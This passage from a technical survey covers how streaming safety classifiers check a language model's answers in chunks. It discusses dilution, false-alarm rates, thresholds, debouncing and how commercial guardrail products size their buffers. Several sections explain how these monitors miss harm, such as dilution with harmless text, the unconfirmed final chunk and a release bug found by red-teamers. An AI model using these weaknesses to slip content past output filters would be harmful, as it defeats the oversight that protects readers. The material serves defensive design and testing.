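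| "shape" | colors color shape | Yes | For now | Withhold |

The first match disappears when the next letter turns "color" into "colors", so the program has to store provisional matches separately from definite ones. If it treated the first match as permanent, it could block an answer that never contained "color" as a separate word.

Frost proves that the stored-state program makes the same decision after every chunk, up to the first block, as a program that rescans the whole prefix. The theorem holds for every text, every rule written in the permitted pattern language and every way of dividing the text into chunks, including growing chunks. The proof shows that, after each character, the stored state gives the same matches as a fresh search, so the two programs agree at the end of each chunk and withhold the same chunk.

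Frost then tested the software on 101,653 cases, each a text with a particular division. Frost made 1,653 of them from texts that should trigger a rule, leaving each text whole and also cutting it in two at every possible character. The other 100,000 used random divisions. The stored-state program, the rescanning program and a version in a second programming language gave the same result in every case.

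The theorem still allows the decision to depend on the schedule. In the example above, both programs withhold "shape" because the text satisfies the rule at that point. If the chunk had been one letter longer and ended in "shapes", both would have released it. A schedule that splits words can therefore cause false alarms. Both programs also release the earlier chunks, so part of a matching passage can still reach the reader.

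The guarantee covers only declared text patterns in basic English characters, not judgments about meaning, so both programs will pass a harmful passage that no pattern describes. Frost founded the company that uses the software, and nobody outside that company has reproduced the tests yet. Caching serves a similar purpose for a language-model classifier, but it can't guarantee that the classifier interprets the earlier text correctly.

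### Short passages in a lot of harmless text

A larger chunk gives the classifier more context, but it can also dilute a short harmful passage with harmless text. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) measured this effect by placing harmful requests and answers inside neutral Wikipedia text. Average recall across 15 classifiers fell from 76% at a total length of 256 words to 25% at about 32,000 words.

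Length alone explains only part of the fall in recall. When the researchers filled the same lengths by repeating the harmful passage, recall fell from 85% to 68%. For answers, recall was 83.5% when the harmful passage made up at least half the text and 33.6% when it made up less than 0.5%. Recall was slightly higher when the added text was neutral and on the same topic than when it was random, so dilution may reduce recall somewhat less in a real answer.

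The shortest texts in this study were 256 words, or about 340 tokens, which is longer than the whole 310-token example answer. Nobody appears to have tested dilution in chunks of 10 to 160 tokens. The trend at shorter lengths is fairly reassuring. The six classifiers that the researchers studied most closely had an average F1 score for harmful text of 82.7 at 256 words, 80.7 at 512 and 73.8 at about 1,000. The average fell to 66.7 at about 2,000 words, which is a little shorter than the 3,100-token answer in earlier comparisons.

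Dilution depends on how much text the classifier reads, which can be more than the newest chunk. Suppose a 20-token harmful passage lies at tokens 201 to 220. If the classifier reads only the new chunk, the passage makes up 12.5% of the fifth chunk in the example schedule, but it would completely fill two 10-token chunks. If the classifier rereads the whole prefix, the passage makes up 6% of the text at token 310 in the example schedule, and 9% at token 220 with 10-token chunks. Small chunks therefore do little to prevent dilution when the classifier rereads everything.

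Rereading has another disadvantage in a long answer, because under gated release the new text is always at the end of the prefix. In *LongGuard*, classifiers were best at finding harm at the beginning of an answer and did worse when it came in the middle or at the end.

The simplest remedy tested was to divide a long text into windows of 64 to 512 words and flag the whole text if any window looked harmful. The classifier also read the whole text as usual, and the window size depended on the text's length. On the main test, this raised the average F1 score from 64.9 to 82.0, but it raised false alarms from 17% to 29%. The classifier had to process between 1.4 and 2.9 times as much text. A system that releases growing chunks could do the same by having the classifier read both the whole answer so far and a recent section of it, although the extra false alarms would make this hard to justify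 for short answers.

Some classifiers can miss a short harmful passage because they average its scores with those of the harmless text around it. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) studied small classifiers called probes, which read a language model's internal state, in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. A simple probe scores each token and averages the scores. If 10 harmful tokens score 0.9 and 150 others score 0.05, the average is only about 0.10.

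Kramár and colleagues instead used the highest-scoring token, or the highest average over any ten consecutive tokens. Both methods would give 0.9 in this example if the ten harmful tokens were consecutive. The researchers tested their probes on users' requests, not on answers, but the arithmetic is the same for a 160-token chunk. A developer who uses large chunks should therefore avoid a classifier that averages its scores over the whole chunk.

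### When the release code is faulty

Harmful text can still reach the reader if the classifier flags it correctly but the system acts too late. Sharma and colleagues found such a fault when they invited 405 people to attack an early version of Anthropic's classifiers. Participants tried to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for rewards of up to $15,000.

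One report seemed to show a single method that worked on all ten questions. The researchers then found that a software error had let participants receive up to 128 tokens, or about 96 words, after the output classifier had flagged harmful content. No improvement to the classifier would have fixed this error. The 128 tokens are eight times the largest gated exposure in the worked cases above.

A developer can check for this kind of error by making the classifier flag a chosen chunk in the complete system, then confirming that no text from that chunk or any later one reaches the screen. Testing the classifier alone wouldn't reveal the error. The test should cover the first chunk, an unfinished final chunk and a chunk that the model completes while another check is still running.

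In one mode, Frost's software runs the stored-state and rescanning programs together and blocks the answer if they disagree. It also records how much text it has checked and scans again at the end if another part of the software has added unchecked text. This final scan can catch that text before release only if it is still in the buffer.

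## How often are harmless answers cut off?

A harmless answer reaches the reader in full only if it passes every check, because one false flag stops the answer and later scores can't restart it. The error rate of a single check therefore understates how often harmless answers are cut off.

### How false alarms add up

Suppose each check has a chance a of flagging a harmless answer, and the checks are independent. The answer passes one check with probability 1 − a and all K checks with probability (1 − a)^K, so

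chance of a false alarm = 1 − (1 − a)^K

The next table applies this with a = 0.5%.

| Schedule | Checks, 310 tokens | Chance of a false alarm | Checks, 3,100 tokens | Chance of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished answer only | 1 | 0.5% | 1 | 0.5% |
| Doubling from 10, capped at 160 | 5 | 2.5% | 23 | 10.9% |
| Fixed chunks of 10 | 31 | 14.4% | 310 | 78.9% |
| Every token | 310 | 78.9% | 3,100 | almost 100% |

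If a developer wants to cut off only 1% of harmless 310-token answers, the classifier can wrongly flag only 0.2% of prefixes when it checks each answer five times, or 0.03% when it checks 31 times.

Real checks aren't independent, because each prefix contains all the earlier ones. If a remark about poison misleads the classifier at token 70, it is still there at token 150. If every check made the same mistakes, 0.5% of harmless answers would be cut off under any schedule. If no two checks ever made a mistake on the same answer, the rates would add up to 2.5% for five checks and 15.5% for 31. The figures in the table are therefore illustrations, and they are much less certain for the schedules with many checks.

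Li and colleagues' tests suggest that the overlap between checks greatly reduces false flags. One of their ordinary classifiers, with 1.5 billion parameters, wrongly flagged 1.85% of harmless answers when it read them whole. Harmless answers in their dataset average about 216 words, or roughly 290 tokens, so independent checks after every token, each with that error rate, would flag more than 99% of them. The classifier flagged 21%, about eleven times its rate for whole answers. Part of the gap between 99% and 21% comes from the stopping rule, which could require up to ten flagged tokens.

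The formula also assumes that every check has the same error rate, which is unlikely when the first covers ten tokens and the fifth covers 310. Suppose the rates in the example schedule are 2%, 1%, 0.5%, 0.5% and 0.5%. The first two checks then account for about two-thirds of the 4.4% total. Growing the chunks mostly removes checks late in the answer, where each check may be least likely to cut off a harmless answer.

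### Measured rates

Yu and colleagues measured what they call the streaming false-positive rate, the share of harmless answers that the classifier flags at least at one prefix. The rate for their own classifier, SentGuard, averaged 7.41% across five test sets, ranging from about 4.5% on WildGuardTest to 15.2% on Safe-RLHF.

They ran the same test on five other safety classifiers and two general-purpose models, GPT-5.5 and Gemini-3.5-Flash. The averages below, except SentGuard's in the second and last columns, are calculated from their results for each test set.

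| Model | False alarms, all five sets | False alarms without StreamSafe | Harmful answers caught within two sentences, all five sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| SentGuard | 7.4% | 8.1% | 90.5% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 9.0% | 8.8% | 53.6% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream, 8B | 9.3% | 8.5% | 69.6% |
| LlamaGuard4, 12B | 11.5% | 7.7% | 58.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 17.8% | 20.5% | 66.3% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen, 8B | 18.5% | 11.8% | 77.9% |
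| WildGuard, 7B | 22.3% | 16.6% | 80.1% |
| LlamaGuard3, 8B | 22.9% | 13.8% | 73.7% |

The third column leaves out StreamSafe, the researchers' own test set, because they trained SentGuard on data of the same kind. Without it, SentGuard's false-alarm rate is close to that of three competitors, and LlamaGuard4's is slightly lower. SentGuard's advantage is catching far more harmful answers early at a similar false-alarm rate.

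StreamSafe also shows that a classifier can score well on complete answers and still flag many harmless ones during streaming. Qwen3Guard-Gen and WildGuard both had F1 scores above 95 out of 100 on StreamSafe's complete answers. When they checked the answers sentence by sentence, each flagged about 45% of the harmless ones at some point.

SentGuard can also label a prefix "uncertain", and Yu and colleagues count that label as a flag in their main streaming tests. A developer could instead stop an answer only when the label is "unsafe". That would cut off fewer harmless answers but let some harmful ones run longer.

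Rates in ordinary use should be much lower, because these test sets are full of questions about weapons, drugs and crime. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reports that a newer version of Anthropic's classifiers flagged 0.05% of real traffic in a trial. But harmless answers vastly outnumber harmful ones. If one answer in 1,000 is harmful, even a false-alarm rate of 0.5% would cut off about five harmless answers for every harmful one the system could catch.

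### Setting the threshold for the whole answer

Making each score accurate, so that about 70% of the prefixes with a score of 0.7 belong to harmful answers, isn't enough to control how often harmless answers are cut off. *E-valuator* (2025), which deals with software that checks the work of AI agents step by step, explains that accurate scores at every step don't determine how often at least one score will cross the threshold in a harmless sequence.

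Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, set the threshold from complete sequences instead. Applied to an answer in chunks, their method would work like this. The developer collects harmless answers, runs the full schedule on each and records its highest harm score, since that score alone decides whether the system would stop it. The developer then chooses the lowest threshold for which

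(number of answers flagged + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ ε

Here n is the number of harmless answers and ε is the highest acceptable false-alarm rate. With 1,000 answers and ε = 1%, the threshold may flag at most nine. With fewer than 99 answers, even a threshold that flags none can't meet the 1% limit.

This method requires no assumption about how the checks are correlated, because the recorded maximum already includes the effect of checking repeatedly. The collected answers must resemble those in real use, however, and the method keeps the rate below the limit only on average over possible collections of answers. Schirmer and colleagues also give a stricter version that keeps the rate below the limit with a chosen probability, such as 95%. A developer who changes the chunk sizes has to repeat the procedure.

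Limiting false alarms doesn't ensure that the classifier catches many harmful answers. The method caught nearly all harmful answers in Li and colleagues' dataset when it used their 1.5-billion-parameter monitor, but fewer than 80% when it used Llama Guard on conversations in which people tried to provoke a model. False alarms stayed within the limit in both tests.

### Stopping before the harm begins

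Some false alarms probably happen because the classifier responds to single words. *FreoStream* gives the example of "how to overdose", which a classifier may block at the last word even when the answer is about preventing overdoses.

The 300 human-marked answers in *NExT-Guard*, described earlier, provide related evidence. Qwen3Guard-Stream and the 7-billion-parameter version of Li and colleagues' monitor, both trained on labels for individual tokens, tended to stop those answers too early.

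NExT-Guard followed the human marks more closely. It uses no token labels. Instead, it applies a sparse autoencoder, which splits a model's internal state into many separate features, to a classifier built for complete texts. The researchers picked the features, typically 32, that best separated safe from unsafe examples, and NExT-Guard adds up the weighted strengths of those features at each token.

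They blame the early stops on overfitting to keywords. That is plausible for Li and colleagues' monitor, whose training data labels every noun and verb in a harmful sentence as harmful. However, all 300 answers contained harmful text, so the test doesn't measure how often harmless answers are cut off. It also compares overall patterns of stopping points, and a classifier that correctly anticipates harm would also appear to stop too early. The result suggests that a classifier with few late detections may be stopping answers on weak evidence.

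### Waiting for a second flag

The most common remedy is to ignore an isolated flag. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes a version called "debouncing", which stops an answer only when the classifier flags two consecutive tokens. With 310 independent checks and a false-alarm rate of 0.5% per check, this would reduce the chance of stopping a harmless answer from 78.9% to about 0.8%. The real improvement is smaller, because the classifier often makes the same mistake on two prefixes that differ by one token.

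Measurements by two teams suggest that requiring two flags in a row can offset much of the effect of frequent checking. Yu and colleagues found that Qwen3Guard-Stream wrongly flagged 3.8% of harmless answers in XSTest, a set designed to sound dangerous, when it checked at the ends of sentences. Kavumba and colleagues checked after every token but required two flags in a row, and measured a rate only slightly higher, 4.6%. The tests may have differed in other ways.

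Li and colleagues' rule stops an answer once it contains a set number of flagged tokens, whether or not they are consecutive. As they raised that number from one to ten, the share of stopped answers that were really harmful rose from about 84% to 98%, while the share of harmful answers caught fell from about 99% to 91%. A total count is also more likely to stop a harmless answer if it is long, because more tokens can be flagged by mistake.

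Because the chunks grow, the wait for the second score gets longer as the answer goes on. The next table is for a system that keeps a flagged chunk hidden until the next check in the example schedule. It excludes the time the check itself takes.

| First flag at token | Next check at token | Tokens held back by then | Extra time, 80 tokens a second | Extra time, 10 tokens a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
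| 10 | 30 | 30 | 0.25 s | 2 s |
| 30 | 70 | 60 | 0.5 s | 4 s |
| 70 | 150 | 120 | 1 s | 8 s |
| 150 | 310 | 240 | 2 s | 16 s |
| 310 | none | – | – | – |

With the fast model, an average reader would notice only the first of these delays. When the system holds back the fourth chunk, the screen already shows 70 tokens, which take 14 seconds to read. With the slow model, the same reader would finish those 70 tokens and then wait 16 seconds for more.

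The last row shows a more serious problem. If the answer ends at token 310, no later check can confirm a flag on the fifth chunk, which contains more than half the answer, so a strict two-flag rule would release that chunk however high its score. The system needs to act on a single flag at the final check or send the text to another classifier. The rule can also miss a short harmful passage in the middle of a long answer if the next chunk adds enough harmless text to bring the score back down.

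Shortening the next chunk after a flag would produce a second score sooner but give the classifier less new evidence. At 80 tokens a second, a system that flagged an answer at token 150 and checked again 10 tokens later would have the second score in an eighth of a second. The two prefixes would be almost identical, though, so the second score would mostly repeat the first.

### Averaging the scores

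Averaging has a similar effect without requiring two flags. Cunningham and colleagues trained a probe that gives every token a raw score, called a logit, and averages the scores of the latest 16 tokens. A logit can be any number, and zero corresponds to a 50% probability of harm. Suppose 15 tokens score −4 and one scores +6. Alone, the +6 token would indicate a 99.8% probability of harm, but the average is about −3.4, which corresponds to a probability of about 3%.

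Averaging delays detection when the harm is real. If the scores change from −4 to +6 where a harmful passage begins, the average doesn't pass zero until the seventh harmful token. This delay matters little inside a 160-token chunk, because the system hasn't yet shown the chunk. It matters more in the first chunk, and a 10-token chunk is too short to fill the averaging window. The system would have to average the scores it has, which gives less protection against a stray score.

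Cunningham and colleagues also changed the training to penalise confident flags on harmless conversations heavily, because one flag blocks everything after it. They compared versions of the probe, each with its threshold set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations. The version with both changes let through the fewest attacks, and the version with neither let through the most. Averaging can therefore improve detection as well as reduce false alarms, because it allows a lower threshold for the same number of wrongful refusals.

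A system that releases growing chunks should average the classifier's scores over the tokens within each chunk, not across successive checks. Averaging the scores from checks at tokens 150 and 310 would cause the same long delay as requiring a second flag.

### Thresholds that depend on position

The earlier suggestion of a higher threshold for the first check can be extended by giving every check its own threshold. Schirmer and colleagues use one threshold throughout and leave separate thresholds for each step to future work. Separate thresholds are fairly practical when the chunks grow, since a 310-token answer needs only five.

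One way to choose the thresholds is to divide an overall limit on false alarms among the checks. The chance of a false alarm at any check can't exceed the sum of the chances at each, however the checks are correlated. A developer who accepts a 1% chance overall could allow 0.1% at each of the first two checks, 0.2% at each of the next two and 0.4% at the fifth. This gives the most sensitive threshold to the largest chunk, where a miss releases the most text. However, it weakens detection at the start, where harm begins in many test answers.

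*Kelp* (2025) trains its classifier to score the first few tokens of every answer as harmless and the last few according to whether the answer is harmful. It also penalises a harm score that falls as the answer continues. Like a high early threshold, this training discourages premature flags but makes harm in the opening words harder to catch.

### Asking a second classifier

Escalation, described earlier, can also reduce wrongful refusals. When the model DeepSeek-R1 wrote the answers, the second check in *FreoStream* reduced wrongful refusals from 20.87% to 9.37%, though it worked less well than with GPT-4o. On one test set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, about 24% were still refused.

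The second check can only cancel flags, and it sometimes cancels a correct one. With GPT-4o, the success rate of a jailbreak that disguises both the request and the answer rose from 25.48% to 27.39%. The reduction in wrongful refusals seems worth that small increase, but an attacker could look for text that fools the second classifier in particular.

### What the reader is left with

If the first check in the example schedule raises a false alarm, the reader sees no answer, so the result looks like an ordinary refusal. After a false alarm at a later check, the reader keeps the first 10, 30, 70 or 150 tokens. The text may stop mid-sentence because the chunks end at fixed positions.

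Nobody appears to have published a study of how people react when a harmless answer stops midway. Schirmer and colleagues note that false alarms interrupt the user and make the model less useful, but they don't measure the effect. The damage presumably depends on what is missing. Part of a history lesson can still be useful, but a program without its last 160 tokens may not run. An answer about a suspected overdose could stop before the instruction to call an ambulance.

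The message that replaces the missing text can reduce some of this harm. It can make clear that an automatic check cut the answer short, so that the reader doesn't mistake the last visible sentence for the end of the advice. For medical questions, it can also include emergency contacts, which are written in advance and so need no check.

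## How do deployed systems size their chunks?

Companies that sell safety checks for streamed answers mostly have the developer choose one chunk size for the whole answer. Some products hold the complete answer instead. Amazon and Microsoft check answers in chunks but don't publish the chunk size for their main services. None of these companies' guides describes chunks that grow.

### One chunk size for the whole answer

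NVIDIA's default is 200-token chunks, with 50 tokens carried over from one chunk to the next. For a faster start, it suggests 50-token chunks with 20 tokens carried over, still showing text before checking it. For more safety, it suggests 300-token chunks with 75 tokens carried over, checking each chunk before showing it.

The safer setting makes the reader wait much longer. A model that writes 80 tokens a second needs 3.75 seconds to fill the first 300-token chunk, and one that writes 20 a second needs 15 seconds. The 310-token example answer would get only two checks, one at token 300 and one at the end.

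NVIDIA's *Stream Smarter and Safer* describes chunk size as a trade-off. Chunks of 200 to 256 tokens give more context to checks like the detection of invented facts. Chunks of 128 tokens reduce the delay but make it easier to miss a violation that spans two chunks. NVIDIA gives no measurements of either effect.

NVIDIA's two guides also differ on how soon text appears under display-first release. According to the blog post, each token goes to the reader as soon as the model writes it, but according to the configuration guide, the package fills a whole chunk, sends it to the reader and then checks it. If the configuration guide is right, a reader waits 2.5 seconds for a 200-token chunk when the model writes 80 tokens a second, and the chunk is still unchecked when it appears. Developers considering this mode for its speed may want to time it first.

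Amazon uses much smaller chunks for agents, programs that use a model to carry out multi-step tasks. According to AWS's *StreamingConfigurations*, the default is to check every 50 characters, or about 12 tokens. Developers can choose a larger interval to reduce the number of calls. At the default, the 310-token answer needs about 25 calls, compared with five in the example schedule.

Kong's *AI AWS Guardrails Policy* describes a similar setting for a gateway, software that passes requests and answers between an application and a model. The gateway collects a fixed number of tokens, such as 50, before each call to Amazon's checker. Alibaba Cloud's *知识问答安全审核接入*, a guide in Chinese, describes a question-answering service that checks streamed answers more often, every 10 characters, which is a short phrase in Chinese.

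### Unpublished sizes and complete answers

Bedrock, Amazon's service for running models, has a default mode that holds "one or more response chunks" of an ordinary answer until the check finishes, according to AWS. The amount held could therefore vary, but AWS doesn't explain how it is set. In the other mode, text goes straight to the reader while the check runs, and the service blocks later chunks once it finds a problem. This mode can't mask sensitive information, presumably because the reader may already have seen it.

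Microsoft's Azure service also holds text back by default. An October 2024 version of Microsoft's *Content filtering* describes a loop that fills a buffer, checks it, releases the text and repeats, but gives no buffer size. Customers could instead choose an option that shows each token immediately and reports a violation within about 1,000 characters of it (roughly 250 tokens). At the time, Microsoft offered this option only to customers it had approved. An April 2026 copy of Microsoft's *Content streaming*, hosted on another website, lists the option as available to all customers.

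In one of Microsoft's examples, a user asks for the lyrics of "Hey Jude" and the model starts to supply them. This filter's first result covers 991 characters of the answer, and the service then stops the stream because it has recognised protected text. By then, the reader could have seen almost 250 tokens of lyrics.

Holding text back protects the reader only if the check runs. Microsoft warns in the 2024 guide that if the filter is down or too slow, the request still completes without filtering, so the developer has to look for an error message in the result. Akka's rule, described earlier, would block the answer in that case. Microsoft's example is an unstreamed answer, and a streamed one might behave differently.

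The time checks take doesn't fully explain the large chunks. Microsoft estimates that its checks add about 50 to 100 milliseconds at each point where they run, such as on the user's request or the model's answer. If checking each chunk takes that long, a model writing 80 tokens a second produces only 4 to 8 tokens in that time, so the filter could keep up with 10-token chunks. Alibaba Cloud also offers a fast checking service for developers who want each segment checked in less than 100 milliseconds.

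Some products have no chunk size because they check the entire answer before showing any of it. OpenAI makes this the default in its package of checks. F5's *Streaming for AI Guardrails* describes a service that collects every piece of a streamed answer, checks the whole text and returns it in one response, even if the application asked for a stream. F5 acknowledges that users then no longer see the text appear as the model writes it.

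According to LiteLLM's *Custom Guardrail*, the software's built-in checks default to holding the complete answer until it passes. A developer's own "post-call" checks default to running only after the reader has received the complete streamed answer, so they can record a problem but can't prevent it. Portkey also streams the answer normally and leaves the developer's application to act on the check's result.

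Alibaba Cloud leaves the chunk size to the application. Besides the two methods described earlier, it offers a service that joins the fragments of an answer for the developer. According to its guide, *Text moderation for streaming output from a language model*, the application sends each new fragment with a session ID, and the service checks it together with the earlier ones. The guide gives two different limits for the joined text, 5,000 and 2,000 characters.

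With this service, the classifier reads more text at each check even when every chunk is the same size, at least until the joined text reaches the limit. The application decides when to send each fragment, so it could also make the chunks grow. A fragment can have at most 600 characters, or about 150 English tokens, so the 160-token chunk in the example schedule would be slightly too long.

| System | Chunk size | Can chunks grow during an answer? | Earlier text included in a check | Does display wait for the check? |
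|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA NeMo Guardrails | 200 tokens by default | No | 50 tokens by default | Only if the developer chooses it |
| AWS Bedrock, model answers | Not published | Not stated | Not stated | Yes, by default |
| AWS Bedrock, agents | At least 50 characters by default | No | Not stated | Not stated |
| Microsoft Azure, default filter | Not published | Not stated | Not stated | Yes |
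| Microsoft Azure, asynchronous filter | Results within about 1,000 characters | Not stated | Some, in Microsoft's example | No |
| OpenAI Guardrails, default | Whole answer | – | – | Yes |
| OpenAI Guardrails, streaming | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | No |
| Alibaba Cloud, joined fragments | Set by the application, up to 600 characters | Yes, if the application does it | Up to 2,000 or 5,000 characters in total | The application decides |
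| Alibaba Cloud, question answering | 10 characters | No | Not stated | Not stated |
| Kong gateway | Set by the developer, such as 50 tokens | No | Not stated | Not stated |

In products that show text before checking it, larger chunks expose the reader to more harmful text. A chunk size that is cautious in a product that checks text first can therefore be risky in these products.

### How pricing affects chunk size

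Alibaba Cloud's price examples show why a developer might prefer large chunks. In these examples, a service answers ten requests a second, with about 1,000 tokens in each answer, and the model costs about 207,000 yuan a month. If the developer pays for each check, checking every 200 tokens adds about 97,200 yuan a month, and checking every 500 adds about 38,800.

Growing chunks would cost more than either. If they double from 10 tokens up to a cap of 150, a 1,000-token answer needs 10 checks, compared with five for 200-token chunks. At the same price per check, those 10 checks would cost about 194,000 yuan a month, almost as much as the model. Fixed chunks of 10 tokens would need 100 checks and cost about 1.9 million yuan. These figures use the price of Alibaba Cloud's standard service. Its service for language models costs twice as much per check.

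Customers can also pay for a fixed capacity, starting at 500 checks a second for about 16,700 yuan a month. The example service writes 10,000 tokens a second, so this is enough for a check every 20 tokens. (Alibaba Cloud's guide gives the interval as 5 to 10 tokens, which doesn't match its traffic figures.) The growing schedule needs only about 100 checks a second on average, but the customer still has to buy 500, so at this volume growing chunks would save no money compared with fixed chunks of 20 tokens.

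Growing chunks therefore save the most money when a developer pays for each check and would otherwise use very small chunks. They save no money if the developer is content with a 200-token first chunk, although they would still shorten the reader's wait for the first text.

### Different buffers for different detectors

The business software company Salesforce has patented a system in which several detectors read the same answer and each can have its own buffer size. The company applied for the patent, *Synchronous and asynchronous content filtering*, in July 2024 and received it in February 2026. In the patent's example, mentioned earlier, a profanity detector has a 5-token buffer and a fact-checking detector has a 20-token buffer.

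A central component records which detectors have checked which tokens. It releases a token only after every detector that must run before display has checked it, and any of these detectors can block it. Other detectors run after display, and the system can remove text from the screen if one of them flags it. The user or organisation can choose which detectors run at each stage. For example, a customer might require the hate speech check before display but let the profanity check run afterwards.

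If the profanity and factual detectors both have to run before display, the reader gets 20-token chunks. The profanity detector checks the answer every five tokens, but nothing can appear until the factual detector has 20. If the factual check moves to after display, the first five tokens can appear as soon as the profanity detector passes them.

Once the answer is complete, the system can review the whole text and remove anything it flags. It tells the user that the review is running, for example with a progress bar, and can disable buttons or copying in the meantime. This gives the detectors the full context they lacked earlier, though the user may already have read the text.

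Salesforce's patent and a growing schedule both account for some judgments needing more text than others. In the patent's example, the buffer size depends on the detector and stays the same throughout the answer, while a growing schedule sets the size by how much of the answer the system has already released. The patent also allows all the detectors to share one buffer size, or to run whenever a condition is met, such as the arrival of a punctuation mark. Checking at punctuation marks produces chunks of uneven length that don't tend to grow.

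The two designs could work together. A profanity detector could keep checking every five tokens while the chunks for a general safety classifier grew from 10 tokens to 160. The reader would see each chunk once both had cleared it. After the first chunk, the profanity detector would then add little beyond letting the system stop the model earlier when the detector found something.

### The search for a growing schedule

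Searches of patents and product guides, including one in Chinese, found no safety system designed to make its second checked chunk larger than its first. The searches were not exhaustive and didn't cover program code. A company could also use growing chunks without disclosing it, and Amazon and Microsoft publish too little about their buffers to rule this out for their systems.

The most clearly uneven schedule is the reverse of growing chunks, with about twice as much new text in the first check as in later ones. A Cisco gateway holds the first 1,024 bytes of an answer by default, or about 256 tokens of plain English. After releasing them, it scans the text again each time another 500 characters arrive, or about 125 tokens. At 80 tokens a second, the reader waits a little over three seconds for the first words.

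Cisco's choice makes some sense if the first check matters most, since harm often begins early in an answer, where a classifier has the least context. But the scans during the stream only match text patterns and don't use a language model to judge meaning. Recognizing a pattern such as a password format takes little context, so these scans would probably work nearly as well with a smaller first chunk.

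Microsoft's examples of its asynchronous filter don't establish whether its chunks grow. In one example, a result covers characters 44 to 198 of the conversation, and a later result covers characters 44 to 571. The later result adds 373 characters to the first 154, but Microsoft leaves out part of the stream between the two results, so there may have been others. In the "Hey Jude" example, the first result already covers 991 characters. The reader also gets all of this text before the filter reports on it, so even a regular pattern of growth wouldn't be gated release in growing chunks.

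A proposal for the website-building system Drupal, *Add streaming-aware guardrails that can buffer and evaluate content in real-time*, would base chunk size on the content. Each check would have one text pattern that starts the buffering and another that ends it, and text outside those patterns could go straight to the reader. For instance, a check for unsafe links could hold text from the start of a web address to its end. This approach suits material with clear boundaries, but a dangerous procedure has no standard opening phrase to start the buffer.

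Product guides thus offer no direct evidence on how well growing chunks work. The lack of examples is only weak evidence against them, because a fixed chunk size is easier to document and test. Many of these products also show text before checking it or hold the whole answer until it is checked, which leaves little reason to vary the chunk size.

### What the size of arriving pieces can show

An outside observer who records the pieces of text a service sends over the network may not be able to tell whether it uses a growing schedule, because large or uneven pieces can have causes unrelated to safety.

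The forum reply to Leo_Smith, mentioned earlier, attributed the size of the pieces sent by Google's Gemini models to network efficiency and throughput, which is the total amount of work the servers can handle. Each message has overhead, so a server can save resources by sending several tokens together. The reply didn't mention safety checks. Google may still use them, but efficiency is enough to explain the large pieces.

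On Azure, safety checks do seem to cause the large chunks. AI SDK's *Azure OpenAI Slow to Stream*, a troubleshooting page for a programming toolkit, describes text that arrives slowly and in large chunks. Some users reported fixing this by switching from Microsoft's default filter to the asynchronous one. This fits Microsoft's description of the default, which holds text until it passes the check. Chunk sizes alone are not enough to tell Azure's cause from Gemini's.

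A long pause before the first words is equally ambiguous. When OpenAI suspects a user of breaking its rules, it may delay a streamed response to run extra checks. The stream begins if the checks pass, and the user sees no text if they fail. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* describes similar delays in ChatGPT and the company's coding tool, Codex. These delays depend on the user or the subject of the request, so two people could see different patterns from the same model.

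Software on the reader's side can also hide the chunks. AI SDK's documentation suggests a smoothing function for Azure's large chunks, so text that appears steadily may have arrived in chunks.

A more convincing test would send the same requests many times with the safety filter in each available mode. If the pieces grew at the same positions in most answers, and stopped growing when the filter no longer held text back, the checks would probably be the cause. The test would have to run at both busy and quiet times, because a server that groups text for efficiency may change piece sizes with demand. The test still couldn't show how much earlier text the classifier read with each piece.

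## When do growing chunks beat the alternatives?

The next table compares six ways of scheduling the same classifier on the 310-token answer. It assumes that the model writes 80 tokens a second, each check takes 36 milliseconds and the classifier rereads the whole prefix. As in the earlier exposure example, harm can begin anywhere and becomes recognisable 15 tokens later.

| What the system holds and checks | First text appears | Average harmful tokens shown | Checks | Tokens the classifier reads |
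|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole answer | 3.91 s | 0 | 1 | 310 |
| Fixed chunks of 200 | 2.54 s | 0.4 | 2 | 510 |
| Example schedule | 0.16 s | 1.4 | 5 | 570 |
| Sentences of 26 tokens | 0.36 s | 4.5 | 12 | 2,026 |
| Fixed chunks of 10 | 0.16 s | 10.5 | 31 | 4,960 |
| Every token | 0.05 s | 15 | 310 | 48,205 |

These figures are calculated, and the last row needs a faster classifier, because a model at this speed writes a token every 12.5 milliseconds.

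The example schedule shows its first words as soon as fixed chunks of 10 do, with a sixth of the checks and about an eighth of the exposure. Compared with fixed chunks of 200, it starts 2.4 seconds sooner, but the classifier reads 12% more text. The averages don't show two weaknesses described earlier. The schedule protects least when harm begins in the first sentence, and a single late miss can release 160 tokens.

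Frequent checks also cause false alarms. In *ADTGuard*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran four separate safety classifiers on the same 1,000 stored answers, once at the end and once every ten tokens. Three of them lost between 5 and 10 points of F1 with the more frequent checks, while the fourth, Qwen3Guard-Stream, lost only 0.6. Extra checks can only add flags, so the whole loss came from harmless answers flagged along the way. The researchers had retrained all four classifiers on labels for complete answers, which may have made them worse at judging partial answers.

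### Whole answers and whole sentences

Holding the whole answer is better when answers are short or the model is very fast. At 80 tokens a second, a 75-token answer is ready in under a second. At 320 tokens a second, almost all of the 310-token answer is ready in that time.

*Hold-Then-Release Safety-Gated Streaming with Dual-Lane Classification and Abuse-Sample Harvesting* (Assuncao, 2026) describes a system for the "ask a question" boxes on public websites that stores the answer as the model writes it, checks the complete text, and then replays it in the original pieces. The reader sees none of a blocked answer, and a clean one looks like ordinary streaming once it starts. But the reader has to wait for the model to finish. The design also keeps the service running if a safety component fails, so an unchecked answer could get through.

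Sentence chunks have the advantage of ending where a thought ends. Wei and colleagues found weak evidence that this matters. SentGuard, Yu and colleagues' classifier, lost about 10 points of F1 on two test sets when it checked every ten tokens, but gained 0.3 to 4.5 points on three others when it checked at the ends of sentences. The test sets and instructions also differed, so the chunk boundaries may not explain the difference.

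The drawback of checking whole sentences is that their length can't be set in advance, and a program or a table may go on for hundreds of tokens without a full stop. A growing schedule can keep the advantage of whole sentences and avoid this problem by treating each chunk size as a minimum, then waiting for the end of the sentence, up to a limit such as 30 more tokens. The reader also never gets an answer that stops mid-sentence, unless the limit is reached first.

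### The case for scoring every token

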